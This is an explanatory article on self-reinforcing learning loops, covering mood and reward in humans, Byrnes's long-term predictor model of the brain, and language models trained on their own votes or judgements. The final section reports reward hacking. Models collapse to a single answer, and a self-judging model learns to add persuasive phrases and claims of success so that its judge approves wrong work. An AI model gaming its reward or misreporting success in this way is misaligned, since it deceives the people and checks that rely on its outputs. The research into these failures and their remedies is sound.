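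People also tend to repeat their last choice, whatever its outcome. This can look like biased learning, because a loss doesn't make them switch. Palminteri and colleagues had tried a model with repetition, but it fitted worse than a model with confirmation bias. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed their data using a model in which the tendency to repeat builds up gradually over many choices. This model fitted best in both experiments. In the experiment that showed only the chosen option's result, adding gradual repetition to a model with unequal learning rates left no detectable difference between the rates (p = 0.88).

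A person who keeps choosing an old option out of habit may still estimate its value correctly, and should then give the right answer when offered a new comparison or asked what the option is worth. If the estimate is biased, the answer would be wrong. Choices alone are poor evidence of which explanation is right. The pain experiments help here because volunteers stated their expectations directly, with no choice to repeat. A painful trial did raise the next expectation even when the next dots were low, but this carry-over affects both kinds of dots, so it can't explain why the gap between them lasts.

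### Mood as a multiplier on reward

Moods can affect how good a reward seems, and rewards affect moods. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, built a model of this loop from four equations:

- δ = r × fᵐ − v
- v ← v + ηᵥδ
- h ← h + ηₕ(δ − h)
- m = tanh(h)

The first equation gives the prediction error δ, which is the reward as the person perceives it minus the learned value v. The actual reward is r, m is mood on a scale from −1 to 1, and f sets how strongly mood affects perceived reward. With f at 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 10.95 when mood is 0.5 and like 9.13 when mood is −0.5. The second equation is the ordinary learning update for v, with step size ηᵥ. The third keeps a running average of recent errors, h, with step size ηₕ, and the last converts that average into mood. There is separate support for the idea that mood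 follows surprise. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* cites evidence that good outcomes feel better when they are unexpected.

A run of pleasant surprises lifts mood, which makes the next rewards seem larger and produces more pleasant surprises. The learned value also climbs, until the rewards no longer exceed it. Mood then fades, the same reward seems smaller than the inflated value, and disappointment lowers mood further.

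Near a neutral mood, raising h by one unit raises the perceived reward, and so the error that h is tracking, by about r × ln f. That product is mood's loop gain. If v stood still, any gain above 1 would make mood run away. Because v catches up, Eldar and Niv's stability condition is looser, and swings persist only if

r × ln f > 1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ

With both step sizes at 0.1, the gain has to exceed 2. For a reward of 10, this happens when f is above about 1.22. The table shows how small swings around that point behave, based on a linear approximation to the equations.

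| f | Mood's loop gain | Small swings, per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | None |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | Shrink by 4.9% |
| 1.2 | 1.82 | Shrink by 0.4% |
| 1.3 | 2.62 | Grow by 3.6%, until mood nears its limits |

Eldar and Niv ran simulations with f set to 1 and to 1.2. At 1, the learned value went to 10 and stayed there. They report that at 1.2, mood and value oscillated without converging. Since 1.2 is just below their threshold, those swings should eventually fade, but they would still be visible after hundreds of rewards.

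In this loop, v cannot stay at a false value. If v stayed at 11, the surprises would stop, mood would return to neutral, and the reward would seem like 10 again. v can settle only at the true reward, with a neutral mood. While the swings last, mood can make a person overrate something and then underrate it.

### The wheel of fortune

To test the model, Eldar and Niv had 56 people learn which slot machines paid out 25 cents most often. Half of them then won $7 on a wheel of fortune and the rest lost $7, and everyone played new machines. At the end, participants chose between machines that had paid equally often, one from before the wheel and one from after.

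People who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood preferred the later machines if they had won on the wheel and the earlier ones if they had lost. Low scorers showed no such preference. In high scorers who had won, the striatum, where activity follows prediction errors, also responded more strongly to the small rewards. The wheel didn't change anyone's estimates of how often each machine paid, so it seems to have changed how good a win felt.

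The preference appeared in two separate samples, of 30 and 26 people, but each time with a p-value of 0.05. The effect on mood was no longer significant by the second game after the wheel. The experiment tested a single change in mood, not the cycle the model predicts, which would take months in bipolar disorder. The threshold for f also depends on the size of the reward, and for a reward of 1 instead of 10, f would have to exceed 7.4. The fitted value of f was above 1.3 in about a quarter of participants, and whether that exceeds the threshold depends on the scale of the rewards in a person's life.

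Later results are mixed. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* used the wheel in two studies and again changed people's mood, but not how often they picked the better option while learning (p = 0.136 and 0.123). Differences in preference appeared one or two days later. In *What is in the feedback*, a sad mood didn't make people learn worse either. Neither result is strong evidence against the model, since a mood that scales all rewards alike leaves their ranking unchanged. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* found that an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, caused good mood to affect learning. The strength of the loop may therefore differ between people and change with treatment.

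A lasting change in how rewarding things feel, unlike a passing mood, changes where the value estimate settles. If someone feels only 70% of every reward, a reward of 10 trains the estimate towards 7, and more experience confirms it. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, contrast this with a low learning rate, which slows learning but doesn't change where the estimate settles. They cite an analysis of 392 experimental sessions that linked depression more to reduced sensitivity to reward than to slow learning, but they describe the brain evidence as inconsistent.

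### Goals decide what counts as a reward

A person's current aim can also turn a neutral event into a reward. In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues had people learn from unfamiliar images whose only value was that the task made them the goal. The images substituted for ordinary rewards and produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. In 2023, Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins proposed that people combine the reward they receive with an internal signal for reaching a goal. This would explain why winning $1 feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. Across seven studies, their model matched or beat a leading alternative in which people rescale rewards to the range on offer.

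Suppose that getting the best available result adds 5 to whatever a person wins. An option that pays $1 when the alternative is $0 then has a learned value of 6, and one that pays $5 when the alternative is $10 has a learned value of 5. If the person later chooses between these two options, they will take the $1. Practice can't correct this, because the person gets the extra 5 on every trial. If the goal comes from outside, this is a fixed bias in the target rather than a loop. But if people set their goals according to what they already value, their estimates help decide which outcomes will reward them, and this creates a loop.

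## What if the brain accepts its own value guess until something overrides it?

In ordinary TD learning, every training target includes a reward, even if that reward is 0. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that in parts of the brain, a learned guess usually serves as its own training target, and outside information replaces it only occasionally. He calls this kind of circuit a long-term predictor. He first described it in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays that he has revised several times, most recently in June 2026.

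### A predictor, a switch and two modes

The first part of the circuit is a short-term predictor. Its input is the context, meaning whatever the animal currently perceives, thinks and plans. It learns to output what its training signal will be a fraction of a second later, say 0.3 seconds. The second part is a switch, which innate wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem controls. The switch has two settings:

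- In **defer-to-predictor mode**, the training signal is a copy of the predictor's own output.
- In **override mode**, innate circuits supply the training signal and ignore the predictor's output.

Byrnes's main example is digestion. An animal digests faster if it starts making enzymes before it eats. Innate circuits can't predict a meal, so they normally produce the amount of enzymes that the predictor outputs. They override the predictor by raising production if food arrives and there are too few enzymes, or lowering it if the animal has been making enzymes for a long time without eating.

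The same kind of circuit could keep a person working towards a goal. Someone who feels cold thinks of a sweater upstairs and goes to get it. The warmth that triggers an override comes only once the sweater is on. During the 30 seconds on the stairs, the innate circuits receive no evidence either way, so they return the predictor's favourable guess, and the person keeps walking.

### When nothing changes

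Suppose a worm digs in the seabed for several minutes. Its context stays the same, and its predictor outputs 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. In defer mode the target is also 4, so there is no error and the worm learns nothing. If the output were 9, the target would also be 9, because the loop gain is exactly 1. As with the student who had no answer key, there is no external anchor.

Only an override can correct the guess. If the guess is 4, an override sets the target to 10, and each update closes a tenth of the gap, the guess rises to 4.6 and stays there until the next override. If three-quarters of the overrides are 10 and the rest are 0, the guess settles around 7.5, where the upward and downward corrections balance.

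Long periods in defer mode slow learning but don't change the value the guess settles on. If one update in 1,000 is an override, the average gain is 0.999, but the guess still equals its average target only when it matches the average override. At 0.3 seconds per update, an override comes every five minutes on average, and an error takes about seven overrides, or 35 minutes, to halve.

However, a gain this close to 1 would magnify any copying error. If the copy came back 0.01 too high each time, the output would settle about 10 too high, because the loop multiplies a steady bias by about 1,000. The model assumes a perfect copy, but real neurons would need very accurate copying or more frequent overrides.

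Byrnes finds an example in a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at high school. A teacher told him to stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He stayed terrified for roughly a quarter of an hour, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. In Byrnes's model, the fear predictor was trained on its own output, so the fear persisted until an innate circuit forced his body to calm down. That override retrained the predictor. An ordinary TD learner with discounting would have become a little less afraid with every harmless moment. The story fits Byrnes's model better, but it is one man's memory, and he may simply have realised that he was safe.

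### When the situation changes

In defer mode, the output after a change becomes the target for the output just before it. This is TD learning with a reward of 0 and no discounting. The table shows three trips to get the sweater. Each trip ends with an override of 10, and each update corrects half of the error. In the top half of the table, the predictor learns about each moment separately. In the bottom half, the thought "I'm getting my sweater" is present throughout, and half of each correction goes to that thought.

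| | Having the idea | On the stairs | At the wardrobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate moments, after trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| After trip 3 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 8.75 |
| Shared thought, after trip 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| After trip 2 | 4.22 | 4.84 | 7.81 |
| After trip 3 | 5.60 | 6.81 | 9.36 |

The top half shows a familiar weakness of TD learning. If each holiday moved value back by only 0.3 seconds, people would need millions of holidays before they could look forward to one a month away. Byrnes answers that the thought of the goal lasts from the plan to the reward, so a single override can make the plan attractive.

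Unlike in the two-state example, sharing doesn't make the estimates grow without limit here, because raising the estimate for the idea by 1 raises its target by only 0.5.

The predictor learns to forecast even a distant override, because until the override arrives, each output is the target for the one before it. One reader of the series asked why, if any output confirms itself, the predictor couldn't output nonsense until a cue showed that the override was near, and only then jump to the right value. That jump would be an error, so training would move the output before the cue toward the output after it. With enough repetition, no predictable jumps remain, and the output equals the average value of the next override.

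Some changes of thought should not count as corrections to the value guess. Suppose a student is wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when a phone alarm goes off. The student's feelings about the alarm are not evidence about whether taking the square root is a good idea. Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, perhaps through a pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum. This would also let people drop a plan halfway and return to it later without losing their motivation.

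### The next reward or the sum of all rewards?

A textbook value estimate predicts the sum of all future rewards, while Byrnes's circuit predicts only the next override. The table compares them without discounting.

| What happens | Next override | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A game of Go that ends in a win, worth 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pain of −1 per second for 20 seconds | −1 | −20 |
| Pain of −1 per second for 40 seconds | −1 | −40 |
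| A sweet worth 1 now, and an injury worth −100 tomorrow | 1 | −99 |

The sum and Byrnes's version agree about Go because there is only one reward. The sum gives every earlier move a reward of 0, while Byrnes's version gives those moves no reward at all.

Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the switch than to the sum, but probably not exactly either. His evidence is that when he stubs a toe, 40 seconds of pain doesn't seem twice as bad as 20, and five minutes later he couldn't say which it was. This is weak evidence against a discounted sum, because with a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the two sums are −8.8 and −9.9, which are hard to tell apart. The example also concerns how people remember pain, which may differ from how they predict it. Byrnes accepts that a sum could fit if the reward itself depended on the value estimate.

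The last row of the table looks like a serious problem for the switch, since people do turn down treats if taking them would mean losing an arm. Byrnes replies that they think explicitly about tomorrow, and that this thought makes the plan unattractive. His model therefore relies more on planning, and under it a person who didn't think about the injury would take the treat.

He also expects the real switch to take a weighted average of the guess and the innate signal. The loop gain is then the weight on the guess. In the pain experiments, expectation had a weight of about 0.21, so the heat supplied most of the signal. On the stairs, the guess would have a weight close to 1.

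### A signal that is partly reward and partly value

In the sweater example, Byrnes calls the signal that comes back from the switch *valence*. As *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* explains, a thought with positive valence stays in mind and may lead to action, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought. Valence in this sense has more to do with motivation than with pleasure, which differs from the usual meaning. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, describes valence as the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings, and says that researchers increasingly regard it as the common currency of intuitive decisions.

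In override mode, valence works like a reward, as when a stubbed toe makes it negative whatever the person expected. In defer mode, it works like a value estimate because it reflects what the person expects to happen later. The predictor's output is a separate signal, which Byrnes calls the valence guess, and it equals valence only when the circuit defers completely.

Overrides can depend on learned guesses too. Someone lying alone in bed can think of something funny and laugh. In Byrnes's account, the laugh comes from a mix of bodily arousal and calm, which other learned predictors can produce in response to a thought. The laugh then triggers a positive override, even though nothing has happened outside the person's head. So although an override comes from outside the predictor it corrects, it doesn't always give the brain a check that is independent of its own guesses.

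Accepting value guesses by default affects whether they end up correct. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats reward signals as evidence about what is good for an agent, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. TD learning with a table of values still converges on the correct values if the signals are noisy but correct on average. It fails if they mislead systematically, as sweetness does when the aim is healthy eating. Overrides from mistaken predictors could mislead in the same way.

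Some neuroscientists, including Hayden and Niv, question whether the brain has any such overall signal that represents value in a common currency. If it doesn't, the circuit might still control salivation or fear, but it could not weigh a sweater against a warm drink in the way Byrnes describes.

### Five arguments for the model

Byrnes has worked through the circuit only in his head and has not simulated it. He gives five reasons for believing that the brain contains many copies of it side by side, including one for valence and others for responses such as goosebumps, stress hormones and salivation.

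One argument for separate predictors in the brain is that they would be useful, since a body that prepares early copes better with a meal or a predator. A second is that they match experience. People salivate before they bite into a cracker, but they can't salivate at will the way they can move a thumb, which suggests that salivation has its own training signal. The third argument is evolutionary. Even a crude version would help a simple animal, and fruit flies have small learning modules that dopamine trains separately. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes a similar variety in mammals, where different types of dopamine neuron often supply different parts of the striatum. These arguments make separate predictors plausible, but they provide little evidence about whether the brain feeds a prediction back as its own target.

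The fourth argument is anatomical. Byrnes places most of the predictors in the striatum and parts of the amygdala. Their outputs go to innate circuits deeper in the brain, and dopamine neurons carry the training signals back. Witten's *The organization of the basal ganglia* gives a more usual division, with learning from correct answers in the cerebellum and reinforcement learning in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Byrnes's circuit would do some of both in the striatum. He says he has no very solid evidence either way, and that he was confused about much of the anatomy in 2022 and has redrawn it several times since.

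His fifth argument is that the model explains some puzzling animal experiments. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, compares two of them:

- Rats learned that a stick coming out of the wall meant a spray of disgustingly salty water, and they avoided it. Researchers then injected chemicals that cause a craving for salt. The rats went straight to the stick and gnawed it, although they had never tasted strong salt while craving it.
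- Hungry rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

Byrnes explains the difference with two kinds of predictor. The valence predictor learns from experience, so its output can't reflect that sugar water is good for thirst until the rat has tried it. The other predictors forecast bodily events, such as the taste of salt, and innate circuits evaluate those forecasts by what the body currently needs, so a craving can make the same forecast attractive immediately. But these forecasts fade within seconds. The salt came as soon as the stick withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap.

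A detail from the original research supports this. Some rats had learned, while very hungry, to press a lever for food. When they were full, they still pressed it often but seldom opened the flap in front of the food. Hunger affected the action next to the food but not the one a few steps earlier.

Byrnes acknowledges that the rats in the salt experiment may have been slightly short of salt earlier in their lives, tasted a little in their feed, and generalised from that. In January 2026 he also weakened his claim about fading, at least for humans, because just thinking about a food that once made someone sick can make them nauseous. The experiments are stronger evidence that innate circuits re-evaluate learned forecasts than that those circuits ever defer to them.

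### What readers objected to

Byrnes says in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that many readers struggled with the model, and he added a new explanation in January 2026. Some of their objections are not just misunderstandings.

One is that the predictor's output can change which override comes next. An animal that makes plenty of enzymes before a meal won't need an upward override, so the circuit can't simply be forecasting an independent event. Byrnes answered with an example in which every override is either 0 or 10:

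| Output | Share of overrides that are 0 | Average override |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 1.8 | 85% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 83% | 1.7 |

The output falls until it reaches 1.7, the average override. Byrnes conceded that "prediction" normally suggests an event the predictor can't influence, but he kept the word because the output matches what follows once learning has finished.

His invented numbers also imply a loop gain of −2, because lowering the output from 1.8 to 1.7 raises the average override from 1.5 to 1.7. Overshooting then keeps the output from settling unless each update closes less than two-thirds of the gap between the output and the average override.

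Another reader pointed out that an oscillating output, like a steady one, can confirm itself. If the predictor predicts exactly 0.3 seconds ahead, an output that repeats every 0.3 seconds matches its own later value. The reader suggested that a loop with a gain near 1 could easily start oscillating this way, and that epileptic seizures might be an example. Byrnes agreed that the oscillation would produce no error but saw no reason for it to start, since the predictor's connections change slowly and a constant input gives a constant output. He added that seizures have many causes and can begin in areas that probably don't make this kind of prediction.

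The reader then asked how a predictor that changes slowly could learn from rare overrides. Byrnes replied that an override can last several seconds, as it would have on the ladder, and that the brain can replay the experience later.

### The closest published model

Byrnes says that a 2024 model by Rachel Lee and colleagues is probably closer to his view than anything else in the literature, though far from a perfect match. It addresses a puzzle about dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual maze. Some of these neurons respond to position, others to the direction of view, and others to cues on one side, yet most respond in much the same way to the reward. A single TD error sent to every neuron would not produce such varied responses to the maze.

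Lee and colleagues divide the value estimate into N channels. Each has a feature of the situation, φᵢ, and a weight, wᵢ, and the total value is the sum of wᵢφᵢ. The dopamine neurons in a channel report only its share of the error:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

Here φᵢ′ is the feature's next value. Suppose there are two channels with weights of 3 and 1, and no discounting. If a cue raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the errors are +3 and −1, which sum to the ordinary TD error of +2. If a reward of 4 arrives while the features stay the same, both errors are +2. The neurons therefore respond differently in the maze but similarly to the reward. In the model, dopamine from different channels mixes before it changes the weights, so learning is the same as in ordinary TD.

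In the maze, the correct turn was towards the side with more cues. Neurons that preferred one side responded much more strongly to a cue there if that side already had more cues than the other. In that case the new cue made a reward more likely, which suggests that the responses reflected prediction errors and not just the sight of a cue. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found visual signals in mice that also fit the model, although these could have come from the superior colliculus, another part of the brain.

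The model resembles Byrnes's mainly in its wiring, in which channels in the striatum loop through different dopamine neurons. But it has no switch, and it predicts a discounted sum of rewards. All its channels contribute to a single value, whereas Byrnes's predictors for goosebumps or salivation each have their own target. Byrnes originally cited the maze recordings as evidence for those separate predictors, but dropped the argument after Nathaniel Daw, one of the model's creators, persuaded him that the recordings had a different explanation.

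Campbell and colleagues' experiment on striatal neurons comes closer to testing defer mode. In pure defer mode, a constant guess produces no error, so dopamine should have stayed normal during constant stimulation, but it stayed below normal. Byrnes acknowledges that the brain may discount future rewards but leaves this out for simplicity. Discounting makes a large difference to his example. With the Campbell group's estimated discount factor of 0.53 per second, a guess that stayed constant for the 30 seconds on the stairs would settle at only about 6% of the sweater's value. With the highest earlier estimate, about 0.9, it would settle at about 25%. These estimates come from mice and delays of a few seconds, so discounting may be much weaker when a person has a plan in mind.

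## What happens when a language model rewards its own answers?

When a language model rewards its own answers, its accuracy usually rises at first. If training continues, the model often becomes more confident while its accuracy falls, because the reward measures agreement with the answers it already tends to give.

Developers turn to self-generated rewards when they have plenty of questions but no answer key. Critic-free methods such as GRPO need only a score for each answer, and the model can supply that score itself in several ways:

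- With a majority vote, the model answers the same question several times. Answers that match the most common one earn 1 and the others earn 0.
- With a confidence reward, an answer earns more if the model gave high probability to the words it wrote, or if it strongly favoured one next word over the rest.
- With self-judgement, the model rereads its solution and answers a question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward depends on the probability it gives to "Yes".

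In each case the model is like the student practising without an answer key, because the reward has no external anchor.

### Why the first preference wins

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. It samples three answers and rewards those in the majority. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average push towards the right answer under a basic training rule:

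push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A right answer earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples is also right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². For a wrong answer, the probability is 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1. The factor p(1 − p) makes the update small when the model is already nearly certain.

If the model starts at 60% correct, the push toward the right answer is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. If it starts at 40%, the push is −0.048, so training makes the right answer rarer. With an answer key, right answers would always get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the last factor would be 1 and the push would be +0.24 from either starting point.

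The push acts on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the table, each update adds five times the average push.

| Updates | Vote, starting at 60% | Vote, starting at 40% | Answer key, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 65.6% | 34.4% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 8.8% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 97.9% |

The push has the same form as a TD error, with the vote as the training target. The right answer wins the vote with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 64.8% when p is 60%, and subtracting p gives 0.048 again. The loop gain is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at 50% and stays above 1 between about 21% and 79%, so a small lead for either answer grows. Near 0% and 100% the gain is below 1, and the model can settle at either end.

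These are averages, and bad luck can reverse a narrow lead. A model that is right 60% of the time still loses about 35% of three-sample votes. Taking more samples reduces the effect of luck but doesn't change which answer the model prefers, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. By their bound, a 201-sample vote picks the wrong answer less than 2% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, and more than 98% of the time if it is right 40% of the time. The model generally can't distinguish these cases without outside help, because the vote is equally decisive in both.

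### A proof of convergence to the first answer

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to questions with many possible answers. In its analysis, each round rewards the most common answer and penalises the model for moving away from its state at the start of that round. If training fully optimised this objective, each round would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the most common answer would go from a 10% share to over 90% in five rounds.

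According to the theorem, if the most common answer never changes and every update makes some progress, the model converges to giving that answer every time. In the ideal case, the combined share of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The penalty doesn't prevent this because its reference point moves along with the model.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. After the first step, the most common answer to each problem had a share of only 7% to 15%. After 50 steps, these answers' shares had risen to between 98.5% and 99.8%, and none had lost its lead.

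In another test, researchers trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in the answer it started with, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its top answer switched between right and wrong.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early on, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the share of samples agreeing with the vote kept rising while accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking.

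The researchers compared five self-generated rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. An earlier study of self-training found the same rise and fall. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) notes that selecting questions with consistent votes only delayed the collapse in that study.

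The way the model failed depended on the reward:

- Majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how sharply the model favours some next words over others, degraded slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a 10-word answer scores 0.35 and a 100-word answer scores about 0.00003.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

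At the extreme, a model gives one answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports this for the same small model under majority voting. The model came to answer "1" almost every time, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. Meanwhile, its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. At the start, "1" was not the model's most likely answer to every question, so the collapse can't be explained by the model converging on its initial top answer to each one.

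### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

He et al. trained with majority-vote rewards on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so training covered the smallest set 600 times and the largest about once. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Repeating the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds gave the same results.

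They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. Training on 512 problems moved the model's outputs about twice as far, by their measure, as training on 32. In one test, they chose 32 training problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. The model's confidence in those wrong answers rose, but its scores on two sets of competition problems still improved.

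Ding offers a more specific explanation. Training on any question changes the parameters that push all answers the same way, such as a bias towards a certain number, while parameters that affect only one question change only when that question comes up. As in the self-excitation of value networks, the danger arises because updating one estimate changes others.

A model might say "yes" 60% of the time on half of a large set of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The average pushes towards "yes" are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel. If random noise raises every "yes" probability by one percentage point, the pushes become about +0.0523 and −0.0435. The average push is then +0.0044, so the shared bias towards "yes" grows.

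If the starting probabilities are 85% and 15%, the same shift produces an average push of about −0.0024, which shrinks the bias. The push changes sign at 79% and 21%, where the loop gain of the vote crosses 1. The outcome of training therefore depends on whether the model becomes sure enough of its answers to individual questions before the shared bias grows too large. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the bias has longer to grow.

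In Ding's model, the log-odds for question i are uᵢ + λv. The first term belongs to that question, v is the shared bias, and λ is how strongly the bias affects each question. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

δ is the size of the initial random bias, F(a) is the push on a question at the starting confidence a, and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Suppose the model starts with 62% confidence in its preferred answers, so F(a) is 0.058, and λ is 0.1. The numerator was about 2.6 in simulations, which gives a critical number of roughly 510 questions, compared with a fitted value of 536 in those runs. By this formula, doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

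In the simulated collapses, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward approached 1. With λ at 0.1, the critical number rose from 189 when the model started 54% sure to 8,740 when it started 75% sure. If it started more than 79% sure of every answer, it never collapsed. The formula is also consistent with the finding that larger data sets are riskier, but it can't yet predict the threshold for a language model because Ding didn't measure λ in one.

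### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network received six digits and had to predict whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly on correct answers, then on the majority vote among its own answers.

Ordinary networks collapsed more often when they had more training questions or started less certain. Another version also processed the input with its halves swapped and subtracted that result from the first. Swapping the halves reverses the correct answer, so the subtraction keeps useful information but cancels any bias that affects both inputs equally. These networks never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared bias, they collapsed again, and almost every run failed when the bias was strong enough. This is good evidence that the shared bias causes the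 collapse in this task.

Predicting the collapse in advance was harder. The best prediction from the untrained network was on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse. One type of network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. This is partly because training changes how strongly questions affect one another, which the theory treats as fixed.

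Ding also tried a bonus for giving the two answers equally often overall. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a rule unrelated to the task.

### Rewarding wrong answers does more harm than missing right ones

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure the errors in a self-generated reward in three ways:

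- Reward noise is the average gap between the reward an answer gets and the one it deserves.
- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average gap between the reward used and the reward that the model's own samples would give. It is 1 when the model alone decides the reward.
- Symmetry bias compares the ratio of missed rewards to undeserved ones with the ratio that random errors would produce. A negative number means too many undeserved rewards.

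Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each. On the first, six answers are right, so the vote makes no errors. On the second, five answers agree on the same wrong result, two are right and one is wrong in another way. The vote gives five undeserved rewards and misses two deserved ones. Over both questions, the noise is 7/16, or about 0.44, and the self-feedback bias is 1. Half of the 16 answers are right, so random errors would produce a ratio of missed to undeserved rewards of 1. The actual ratio is 2/5, which makes the symmetry bias −0.6.

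To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic, adding controlled errors to the true rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, the model ended up worse when more of the errors rewarded wrong answers. A missed reward only weakens the push towards the right answer, while an undeserved one also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Stronger self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and did harm when it was wrong.

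The researchers' remedy is an ensemble of two copies of the model. Both copies answer each question, and their pooled answers determine the reward. When the pooled vote is less certain, the method gives more partial credit to minority answers and trains less on the majority answer. After training, the researchers merge the copies into a single model. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on six sets of competition problems.

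| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model as its own judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement across reworded questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The ensemble nearly matched training on true answers, but every self-generated reward in the table lowered the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in eight tries. This fits the theory that these rewards make the model's most common answers even more common, since the model also loses correct answers that it used to give occasionally.

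The ensemble makes the reward depend less on either copy, but both copies still learn from the same pool of answers, and the vote can't correct a mistake they share.

### When the model is its own judge

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a model's judgment of its own solutions as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, and asked it after each solution whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as it did in training with true answers.

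When training continued for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases that made the judge output "Yes", such as claims that its answer was the only logical conclusion. It also repeated the final answer many times. Accuracy peaked and then declined even with two other judges whose parameters stayed fixed during training, because the model could learn to exploit a fixed weakness.

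Rentschler and Roberts tried adding more judges, averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three fixed models, but the model still found wrong solutions that most of them accepted. Tan and colleagues had more success with an ensemble that compared independently written answers instead of having several judges read the same persuasive text.

Putting the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of questions worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given answers to 10% of questions. With 1%, accuracy fell only slightly, and the late collapse did not occur.

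So few known answers may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". If persuasive wording raises that probability from 90% to 99% on an ordinary question, the reward rises by about 0.1. On a question with a known answer, the judge might give "Yes" a probability of 99% for a right solution and 0.1% for a wrong one, a difference in reward of 6.9. One such comparison then counts about 70 times as much as the persuasive wording. The result comes from one model on school mathematics, so 1% known answers may not be enough elsewhere.

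Developers of larger systems have run into the same problem. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, and used another language model to judge the predictions. The models began to add self-praise to their predictions, including claims that an operation had completed successfully. The team added a rule-based check for some of the data and combined it with the judge's score in a ratio of 1 to 9. It also hid the models' reasoning from the judge.

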